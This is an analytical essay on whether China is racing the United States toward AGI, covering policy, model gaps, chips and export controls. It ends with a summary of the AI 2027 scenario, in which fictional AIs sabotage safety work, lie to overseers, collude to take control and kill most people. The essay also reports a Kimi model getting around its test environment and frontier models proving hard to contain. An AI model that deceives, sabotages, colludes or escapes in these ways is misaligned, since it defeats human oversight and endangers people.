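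Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, told Thompson that Chinese companies are more serious about AGI and self-improving AI than most people believe, and called himself an outlier for thinking so. Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, lists AGI and globalisation as its goals, and other companies tell shareholders that they are working on self-improvement. Chorzempa says that these companies see themselves as fast followers and expect to benefit from American work on safety and security. A fast follower will try to keep up with the leader even if it has no plan to win, so the leader will feel pressure whatever Beijing intends.

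CNAS considered four interpretations of China's approach to AGI and concluded that it was a "messy and still-developing mix" of all of them. AGI is rising on Beijing's list of AI priorities, but it is not the "North Star" for Chinese AI that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. This fits the rest of the evidence better than the view that China is racing for AGI or the view that it is ignoring it, because goals differ within China. DeepSeek wants AGI, many provincial officials want investment, and the State Council wants higher productivity.

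Chinese views on AGI could also change. In a December 2025 interview that Qian quotes, Dean Ball, the former Trump administration adviser, said he was thankful that China did not seem convinced of AGI's importance. He worried about what would happen if it became convinced late, because a country that starts later has to pay more to catch up, and he said that "dangerous outcomes are very possible."

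Beijing has already changed course in this way over chips. Chan describes China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips as "Manhattan Project-like" and says that two rounds of American restrictions, under Trump's first administration and under Biden in 2022 and 2023, together greatly accelerated it. By 2025 Chinese companies supplied 41% of the AI chips sold in China, up from a tenth or less before 2023. Chinese factories still struggle to make the most advanced chips in large numbers, even with this level of state support. An AGI programme could start faster because the laboratories already exist, but it would soon be short of advanced chips too.

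China's security services have begun to give their government a reason to race for AGI. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI could seriously threaten China's critical computer systems, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Chen called for stronger AI security, but a government that believes its rival's models threaten those systems may also want equally capable models of its own.

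### What officials write about losing control

There was already discussion of AI risk in China by 2024, although The Wire China reports that American policymakers often hear there is little. In September 2024, a safety framework overseen by China's internet regulator said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. A new version a year later added that AI might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. In May 2026, the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which tell developers to become better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour and say that users should keep the final decision. Unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, according to The Straits Times.

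On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). In it, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. In an intelligence explosion, Qing wrote, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. The essay does not name any models, but British government testers had reported in August that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had got around the restrictions of its test environment.

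According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Qiushi's website (求是网) repeated it eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so it was not a slip. Even so, some readers see it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

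The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, after passages on faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and electricity systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan then discusses the unequal distribution of AI between rich and poor countries and criticises unilateral export controls. The essay calls for red lines and for AI to remain under human control, but not for slower development. It proposes that countries start by cooperating where they disagree least, on matters such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, though this would do little to prevent an intelligence explosion.

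The warning could be a sign of caution or of racing. A government that thinks AI could escape control has a reason to move carefully and seek an agreement. But it also has to take seriously the idea that AI could quickly become far more capable than people, which persuaded many Americans to race. China's leaders had shown little public sign of believing that AI could advance this way. If Sheehan is right that they judge new evidence with an open mind, the AI incidents of 2026 may be changing their views, and it is not clear which policy they would then choose.

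### What a state push would look like

Outsiders need to know what to watch for because Beijing could change its mind. CNAS recommends that the United States develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the abilities of the leading models. The chip drive is an example of how China organises a national effort. The state supports many companies at once, Huawei coordinates much of their work, and the latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures". A similar programme for AGI would probably produce several of the following signs.

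| Sign | Position in late 2026 | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A national plan gives AGI a definition, a deadline and a budget | Officials treat AGI as a direction to explore, and AI Plus sets targets for adoption | Officials may be using the term for AI in general |
| The state gathers chips from several companies for one laboratory's training runs | Liang says that DeepSeek is held back by a lack of computing power | A data centre built to serve customers can look similar from outside |
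| One organisation gains authority over competing laboratories | Huawei has a coordinating role in chipmaking, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot still compete | The government may want to reduce waste |
| Leading laboratories stop publishing their models and methods | Liang says DeepSeek publishes the same models that it runs itself | Companies may want to protect their profits |
| The state becomes the main investor in a leading laboratory | A national AI fund was one of several investors in DeepSeek's first round | The government may want a share of a successful company |

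The third column is a reason not to rely on any one sign. For instance, if DeepSeek stopped publishing its models, it might have decided to charge more for them. Liang says publishing is good for morale and currently costs his company almost nothing, because its prices are too low for other firms to undercut it using the same models. If DeepSeek stopped publishing while its prices stayed low, a commercial explanation would be harder to believe.

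Secrecy would also make the other signs harder to see. An earlier CSET study, *China's Cognitive AI Research*, proposed following Chinese AGI work through its scientific literature and warned that the United States and its allies could not yet gather enough detail to make rational decisions about it. Following the literature works only as long as Chinese researchers publish. Analysts would need to know who normally publishes, and how much, to notice when a group publishes less or stops.

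The most informative sign that China was racing for AGI would be officials moving advanced chips from paying customers to a single research team. A government can write AGI into a plan without spending anything on it, but China does not have enough of these chips for both AI Plus and a laboratory trying to match the largest American training runs. Moving them would sacrifice the goal officials have pursued most consistently, and Chinese companies would notice the shortage even if nobody announced the reason.

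## Who is ahead at the end of 2026

The United States is ahead of China on most of the inputs to AGI, but by very different margins. The best public American models are roughly three to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones, depending on the test. Nvidia will make about 25 times as much computing power in 2026 as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. China has more electricity and publishes better open-weight models.

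### How far behind Chinese models are

One way to estimate the gap is to find the first American model that was as good as the best Chinese one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis publishes to compare models over time on a common scale. On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

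The lag depends on the date used to measure it. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that because Kimi's score stayed the same. Counting from 23 October, when customers could first use the model through Moonshot's own service, would give 52 days. The lag measures how old Kimi's level of ability is, so Moonshot will need 93 days to match Fable 5.2 only if it improves as fast as Anthropic did.

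Artificial Analysis also ranks models on its Intelligence Index, whose tests change between versions. At launch, Kimi scored 55, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which all scored 53 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Only Claude Opus 5.5 ranked higher. Six weeks later, after further American releases, Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

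*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Kimi also ranked above DeepSeek's latest model, V4.1 Flash, at launch. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is harder to place. Alibaba kept the weights private, so Raschka's comparison does not include it. *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported that Alibaba launched the model in mid-November and claimed that it rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI. If that claim is right, the best Chinese model may be less than 93 days behind.

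### Why the estimates disagree

In the spring, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a much larger gap. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* concluded that the model, then the strongest Chinese one CAISI had evaluated, was about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own test results implied a gap of two months, and *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Intelligence Index, puts it at 2.2 months.

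CAISI borrowed its method from the statistics of school exams, treating each model as a student and each task as an exam question:

probability that a model solves a task = σ(ability − difficulty)

The function σ turns the difference between a model's ability and a task's difficulty into a probability between 0 and 1. When the two are equal, the model solves the task half the time. CAISI chose the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests. It gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

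On the resulting scale, a gain of 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times higher. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek's model would succeed about 7% of the time. DeepSeek's model was close in ability to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

The difference between the two models was very uneven:

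| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32%, estimated from a sample |

DeepSeek nearly matched GPT-5.5 on the well-known public tests in mathematics and science. It did far worse on the puzzles and the software test, whose tasks are not public. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train for a public test deliberately, or train on its questions by accident because they have spread across the internet. Public tests also become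 too easy, and when every good model scores above 95%, a large difference in ability may produce only a small difference in scores.

CAISI is part of the US government, which wants the US to be ahead, but it chose its tests before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes it less likely that CAISI ran the model incorrectly. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight than DeepSeek's for judging how a model will handle unfamiliar work.

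Researchers disagree even on whether the gap is growing. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that it peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has shrunk since, while *How far behind are open models?* reports that it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The gap is hard to measure partly because the tests that separated good models from bad ones in 2023 no longer do. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, therefore divides the history of open models into eras instead of relying on one fixed set of tests.

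Other recent estimates fall between the extremes. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months on the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts the American lead at six to nine months. CAISI's eight-month estimate is for an April model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is much newer, so the gap in December may be three months on familiar tasks and longer on unfamiliar ones.

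The gap can also close quickly in a single field. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a July test in which British and American government testers gave Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, a known software flaw and measured how often it could build a working attack. K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Three months later, K3.1 Pro scored 81% on a hacking test on which K3 had scored 33%, The Next Web reported. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the new model's training, which lowered its score from 90.5%.

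### Models that nobody outside can test

These comparisons leave out unreleased models. Raschka acknowledges that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but DeepSeek's founder says the company publishes the same models it runs. Including unreleased models would therefore probably favour the United States.

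Release dates can understate the American lead. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and a Chinese company finishes and releases an equally good one in August. The gap between releases is three months, but the Chinese company is seven months behind. If American companies start holding models back for longer because they doubt they can control them, the gap between releases will shrink even though China has not caught up. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

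An unreleased model can still speed up its owner's research, so it counts in a race to AGI. It contributes little to diffusion, because other companies and most of the government cannot use it. Chinese developers also cannot distil it without access.

### Chips and data centres

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity from satellite images. They measured the cooling equipment on each building, because a building can run only as many chips as it can cool, and used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the campus holds 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the weaker 910B. Together these are equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip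 that analysts use as a common unit.

Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate for Horinger has a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The size of a single site matters most for training, because a very large model is easier to train on chips in one place.

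Estimates for whole countries show a smaller gap. Wang puts US computing power at about seven times China's, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine times. These totals depend on whether an analyst counts the chips inside a country, the chips its companies own or the chips they can use.

The gap in new chips is much larger. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. The average Nvidia chip is also far more powerful, so Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million. That puts Huawei at about 4% of Nvidia's output (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compared the two companies' roadmaps and also got 4% for 2026, falling to 2% in 2027. The percentage can fall even while Huawei's output grows, if Nvidia's grows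 faster.

These percentages compare Huawei with Nvidia, not China with the United States. Nvidia sells chips around the world, Google designs its own, and Huawei has Chinese competitors such as Cambricon and Alibaba. China also has foreign chips from earlier years and rents others abroad, so its national total is closer to the American one than Huawei's output would suggest.

Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American export controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of this year's Huawei chips contain high-bandwidth memory made in China, while another 750,000 use slower memory. If Huawei relies only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around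 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and it plans to ship a system of 8,192 chips by the end of the year. Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in this area, though Huawei has not published enough data to show how well the largest system works. Data may have to pass through several crowded connections to cross the system, so the software has to keep chips that communicate often close together.

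DeepSeek's experience shows that training a model on Huawei's chips is much harder than running one. The company tried to train its R2 model on them but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek told TechNode that by December 2026 Huawei's newer Ascend 950 was handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. If other companies can also train on domestic chips, American controls will have less effect on training, though China will still be short of chips.

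### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies have two ways around the shortage besides distillation: smuggling chips or parts into China, and renting chips that stay abroad.

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News. Epoch AI tested how much smuggled memory could help Huawei by assuming an implausibly large flow of ten times China's own supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Even then, Huawei's output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Smuggling finished Nvidia chips would help China more, because each one includes a better processor as well as the memory.

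Renting foreign chips has been easier, because export controls did not stop Chinese companies from using them over the internet. ServerNews, a Russian trade site citing the South China Morning Post, reports that rented foreign computing power will give China about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is slightly more than Huawei's output for the year and about 12 times the capacity of Horinger.

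American rules also had gaps. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. That May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, which left it unclear whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licences. Quartz (2026) reported that some subsidiaries may have obtained Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips during this period in countries such as Malaysia. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that the subsidiaries did need licences, wherever they were (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

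The administration had meanwhile loosened the rules on direct sales. Since 15 January 2026 it has reviewed applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case instead of refusing them by default, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Sellers must show that there are enough chips for American customers and that buyers will not give others remote access to the chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that sales of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. A generous licensing policy could therefore undo much of what the controls achieve.

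### The rule of 19 November

The new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the limits on shipping chips by renting computing power from data centres in third countries, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or parent company in China.

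Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. That equals roughly 750 H100s, less than 1% of Horinger's capacity. Linked data centres count as one, so a provider cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among several buildings. The rule also applies when someone who already has the chips transfers them or changes their use.

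Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may face restrictions on future chips. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except those for American-owned users. It formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The rule's effect will depend on how many licences the government grants and whether it can identify Chinese customers who rent through intermediaries. The rule could also change, since BIS is accepting comments until 19 January. In early December, Congress was considering its own stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill.

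Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its average lag behind the American frontier would then grow even if each new model came as close to that frontier as the last, because a model falls further behind until its successor arrives. Releasing a model every 12 months instead of every six would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag. China's lag would grow less if Alibaba or DeepSeek released strong models in between.

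The technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the American lead as growing from between three and six months to nine months as the US government and the laboratories act against smuggling, renting and distillation at the same time. That is plausible, but the rule was only two weeks old in early December. Chinese companies may also already have enough computing power to finish their next models, in which case the effect would appear in later releases.

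### Electricity, money, talent and adoption

China has the advantage in electricity, generating more than twice as much as the United States. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how China's enormous construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap in AI. The totals are reliable, but they do not show how much of that electricity is available where companies want to build data centres.

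Electricity is also useful only to companies that have chips to run on it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site's power for computing will double by early 2028, from 170 to 351 megawatts, but that its computing capacity will rise by only about three-quarters. American companies can get more out of scarce power by buying better chips. Nvidia says its new Rubin design delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous generation. China's surplus would matter more if Huawei could make far more chips, since China could then use the extra power to run them despite their inefficiency.

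The United States leads in private investment, and its biggest technology companies each plan to spend about nine times as much as Alibaba. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July, which helps them pay for chips and staff. Company spending is fairly well documented, but Chinese state support is harder to add up because it comes through national funds, provincial governments and cheap land or power. A dollar also buys less computing in China if the buyer can't legally get the best chips.

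Wang says American laboratories also attract researchers from China because they offer higher salaries, much more computing power and talented colleagues. Part of the talent gap therefore comes from the compute gap and would shrink if China had more chips. The talent gap is hard to measure. A Chinese graduate working at OpenAI counts towards China in a tally by nationality but towards the United States in a tally by employer, and only a few hundred people in either country may have trained a frontier model.

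Adoption is the input with the weakest evidence. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has found that surveys comparing AI use in the two countries conflict. Surveys can measure different things, since someone who has tried a chatbot once and a factory that depends on AI every day may both count as users. China's official adoption targets will not settle which country uses AI more, because they cover smart devices as well as AI agents.

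Chinese models are often cheaper than similar American ones, but American companies compete on price too. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 for every million tokens (fragments of text) it reads and $10 for every million it writes, which is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

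### How the ranking depends on the measure

| Measure | Leader | Size of the lead | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best public model | United States | Three to nine months | Many tests, which disagree |
| Best unreleased model | Probably the United States | Unknown | Press reports and company statements |
| Best open-weight model | China | About three months | One index, in December 2026 |
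| National computing power | United States | Seven to nine times | Rough estimates |
| Leading chipmaker's output in 2026 | United States | About 25 times | Uncertain in detail, but the gap is far larger than the error |
| Electricity | China | More than double | Firm for the total, weaker for AI |
| Private investment | United States | About nine times per company | Published company plans |
| Talent | United States | No agreed measure | Weak |
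| Adoption | Unclear | Unclear | Surveys conflict |

China leads in open-weight models on the same index that puts it 93 days behind the frontier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, about three months behind Kimi. A Brazilian company that wants to run a model on its own computers would reasonably say that China is winning, but a general worried about which country will build AGI first would care more about unreleased models and computing power, and would say that the United States is winning.

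China is only months behind the United States, even though it has a seventh or a ninth of the computing power. Chinese laboratories make up much of the difference by using more efficient algorithms and learning from American models. A follower can stay close this way as long as the leader's results are visible.

Parrack argues that the gap in chips will matter more as AI improves, because the country with nine times as many chips could run about nine times as many automated scientists and other workers. Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its chips while the United States, whose companies compete with one another, could not. If four American companies divided the country's computing power equally, each would have only a little more than twice as much as a single Chinese project.

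## AI 2027: a scenario in which China stays months behind

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a scenario in which a single Chinese project races against several competing American companies. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who turned his four co-authors' material into a story. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

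AI 2027 is intended as a forecast rather than a recommendation. Its authors set the story in 2027 because they considered it the most likely single year for AGI. But their median estimates for its arrival ranged from 2028 to 2035, so none of them thought AGI was more likely than not by the end of 2027.

### OpenBrain and DeepCent

The story follows two fictional companies. OpenBrain leads American AI, with its domestic rivals three to nine months behind, and DeepCent represents China's best laboratories. By early 2026, OpenBrain is using its own models to improve its algorithms 50% faster than its staff could without them.

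In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, and China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. China's leader has always preferred factories to software, but he now commits the country to AGI. He begins merging Chinese AI research into a collective led by DeepCent and orders a giant data centre at Tianwan, the world's largest nuclear power plant. The collective soon uses almost half of China's AI chips, and more than 80% of new ones go to Tianwan. Most of the chips outside the collective run services such as social media recommendations or sit in clusters too small and scattered to combine.

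In the notes to *AI 2027*, China has the equivalent of 3 million Nvidia H100s in mid-2026, twice as many as a year earlier. Huawei makes 800,000 of the additional 1.5 million, smugglers bring in 450,000, and Chinese companies import 250,000 legally.

China's spies believe they can steal a model's weights (its trained parameters) from OpenBrain, but perhaps only once, because the company would then tighten its security. They wait for a better model and in February 2027 take Agent-2, which can triple the speed of OpenBrain's research on algorithms. Using an insider's credentials, they copy about 4% of the model from each of 25 servers in under two hours. The American president orders cyberattacks in retaliation, but the attacks do little damage because China has cut its Tianwan data center off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

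The theft helps DeepCent, but the company has only half of OpenBrain's computing power. By August 2027, AI makes research on algorithms 25 times faster at OpenBrain and 10 times faster at DeepCent, which is two months behind. China approaches American diplomats about an arms control treaty, without success.

### Two months to decide

In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research. The company's safety team notices that Agent-4 does better on some safety tasks when random noise is added to the model, as if it had been using its intelligence to sabotage the work. Other tests suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to. The team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to its predecessor, but the evidence is circumstantial. After a whistleblower leaks the team's memo, a committee of company leaders and government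 officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

Aschenbrenner wanted a large American lead so that the country could pause at a moment like this without falling behind. With a two-month lead, waiting for proof could mean losing first place, and the committee believes whoever is first will control the future. Its members could try to preserve the lead by bombing Chinese data centres or negotiating a last-minute treaty, but both seem extreme and unlikely to them.

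The summary of *AI 2027* says the officials and executives who make the decision have another motive to continue, because they would lose a lot of power if they slowed the research. Competition with China gives them a respectable reason to continue, which is also in their own interest. The story splits at this point, with the committee voting 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

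In the *AI 2027* race ending, OpenBrain makes a few superficial fixes and carries on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of to people. By November DeepCent is three months behind, so racing has widened the American lead. China's leader fears being overthrown and has seen evidence that AI systems may be disloyal, so he offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders tell the president they shouldn't stop while they are winning, and he agrees. In 2028 the American and Chinese AI systems each persuade their own country to build robot armies against the other. The following year they propose a peace treaty that puts a jointly designed AI in charge, but that AI serves only the two systems. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

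In the *AI 2027* slowdown ending, the safety team proves that Agent-4 has been lying and shuts it down. The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in readable English, which makes it easier to supervise but much less capable. It speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. DeepCent catches up by December 2027. By then, the president has used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to move the computing power of five other American companies to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%, five times China's. OpenBrain regains the lead within two months, and American cyberattacks slow China's progress by 40%.

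DeepCent suspects that its own AI is disloyal too, but it cannot slow down without falling further behind. China has already pooled its chips, so it has no reserve. In July 2028 DeepCent's AI secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. The Chinese and American AIs agree on a treaty that looks fair to both governments, and in 2030 they help protesters overthrow the Communist Party in a bloodless coup.

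In both endings, China's leaders want a mutual slowdown and their own AI turns against them. Human negotiators never reach an agreement on their own. In the second ending, the United States survives despite its caution only because it has so many chips outside its leading project. AI 2027 says that this ending relies on optimistic technical assumptions, and it does not recommend the ending as a plan.

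### From five times the chips to a lead of months

Many readers thought the scenario underestimated China. The AI Futures Project responded with an essay, *Why America Wins*, based mostly on computing power. The project estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, and expected those shares to stay about the same through 2027. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies, and export controls had raised their cost of computing power by around 60%, so they were buying roughly a sixth as much computing power.

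But a laboratory can train only on the chips it controls, so the ratio between the top projects matters more than the ratio between the countries. It depends on which country pools its chips:

| Arrangement | Top American project's share of world compute | Top Chinese project's share | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country pools (2024) | About 15% (Google) | About 1% (DeepSeek) | 15 times |
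| Only China pools | 15–20% | 10% | 1.5 to 2 times |
| Both pool (the slowdown ending) | 50% | 10% | 5 times |

AI 2027 uses the second row, in which China puts two-thirds of its 15% into one project while American companies go on competing with one another. It describes this as generous to China because it assumes fast, nearly complete pooling there, almost none in the United States, and continued poor enforcement of export controls.

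They do not explain how they convert this advantage into a lag of three to six months, but a rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. In the scenario, computing power doubles every year, and better algorithms contribute about as much to progress as additional chips do. Effective compute therefore grows about fourfold a year. If both countries have the same algorithms:

lag in months = 12 × log(American advantage) ÷ log(4)

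An advantage of 1.5 times leaves China three and a half months behind, and a twofold advantage leaves it six months behind. If the United States also pooled its chips, its advantage would be fivefold and China would be about 14 months behind.

The calculation works badly for the first row, though, because it puts DeepSeek almost two years behind Google when DeepSeek was only months behind the leading American companies. Part of the reason is that Google uses many of its chips for other things. Followers also learn from leaders. According to the essay, algorithmic secrets leak constantly through published papers, staff who change jobs and conversations with the models. The more secrets leak, the less a country gains from having more chips, and the less China needs to pool its own to stay close.

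### Whether more researchers could make up for fewer chips

China has four times the population of the United States and produces twice as many PhDs in science and engineering. AI 2027 questions whether this gives China more AI talent, because American companies recruit worldwide. It adds that if Chinese researchers found better algorithms, the Americans would soon learn them too.

Their third argument is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. They imagine near-superintelligent AI systems multiplying the number of researchers by 1,000, with each as good as the best human. In their model this makes research only 25 times faster, because the researchers must share computers for experiments. They write that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times "barely even registers" compared with a factor of 1,000. They also point out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on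 staff.

But their own numbers suggest that it could matter. Suppose the same percentage increase in talent always produces the same percentage increase in speed. The relationship that turns 1,000 into 25 is then:

research speed = talent^0.47

If China had four times the talent, its research would go 1.9 times as fast. If American algorithms doubled in efficiency every year, Chinese ones would improve by a factor of 3.7 a year, which would cancel out a twofold American advantage in computing power in little more than a year. The real effect would be smaller because China would have fewer chips for experiments, and the returns from adding researchers may diminish at a different rate. Even so, the better reasons for discounting Chinese talent are that China may not have more of it, that algorithms leak between countries, and that AI systems may soon do most of the research.

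### What China has done since

The scenario was roughly right about the gap. It put DeepCent about six months behind in mid-2026, and the best public Chinese models were three to nine months behind at the end of the year. Its figure for Huawei was also close to Epoch AI's estimate that the company would make 880,000 H100 equivalents in 2026. It did not account for the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which adds about another million H100 equivalents.

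There is no public sign that China has pooled its chips, as it does in the scenario. Tianwan there has the equivalent of 2 million H100s by February 2027, about 25 times as many as the real campus at Horinger. China's leading laboratories still compete with one another, and even Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it has trained its own model on domestic chips that would presumably have gone to a national project. This fits Chan's view that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI.

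The earliest stage of the fictional project would be harder to rule out, because companies begin by sharing only ideas while they finish their existing work, and satellites could not detect that sharing. If China has stayed within months of the United States without pooling its chips, it could still pool them to catch up, a step it would have taken by now in the scenario.

Chinese companies have relied on distillation instead of stealing weights. Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee in April 2026 that all the major American AI companies, including Google, Anthropic and xAI, had accused Chinese firms of distillation. In the scenario, distillation would not be enough because OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 private, so China has to steal it. If real American companies also withhold their best models, China will have more reason to try stealing their weights.

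*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) revises AI 2027's view of the American side. It notes that several American companies were competing for the lead and presents a new version of the scenario in which two rivals are just one month behind OpenBrain. Slowing down would be harder in that case, because OpenBrain would lose its lead to an American company before DeepCent caught up. A treaty with China would not remove the pressure unless the American companies also agreed to slow down or their government made them.

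### The forecast moves back to 2027

The authors' expected dates moved later after publication and then earlier again. By December 2025 Kokotajlo gave even odds of an "automated coder" by late 2029, meaning an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. By April 2026 he had moved the date to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

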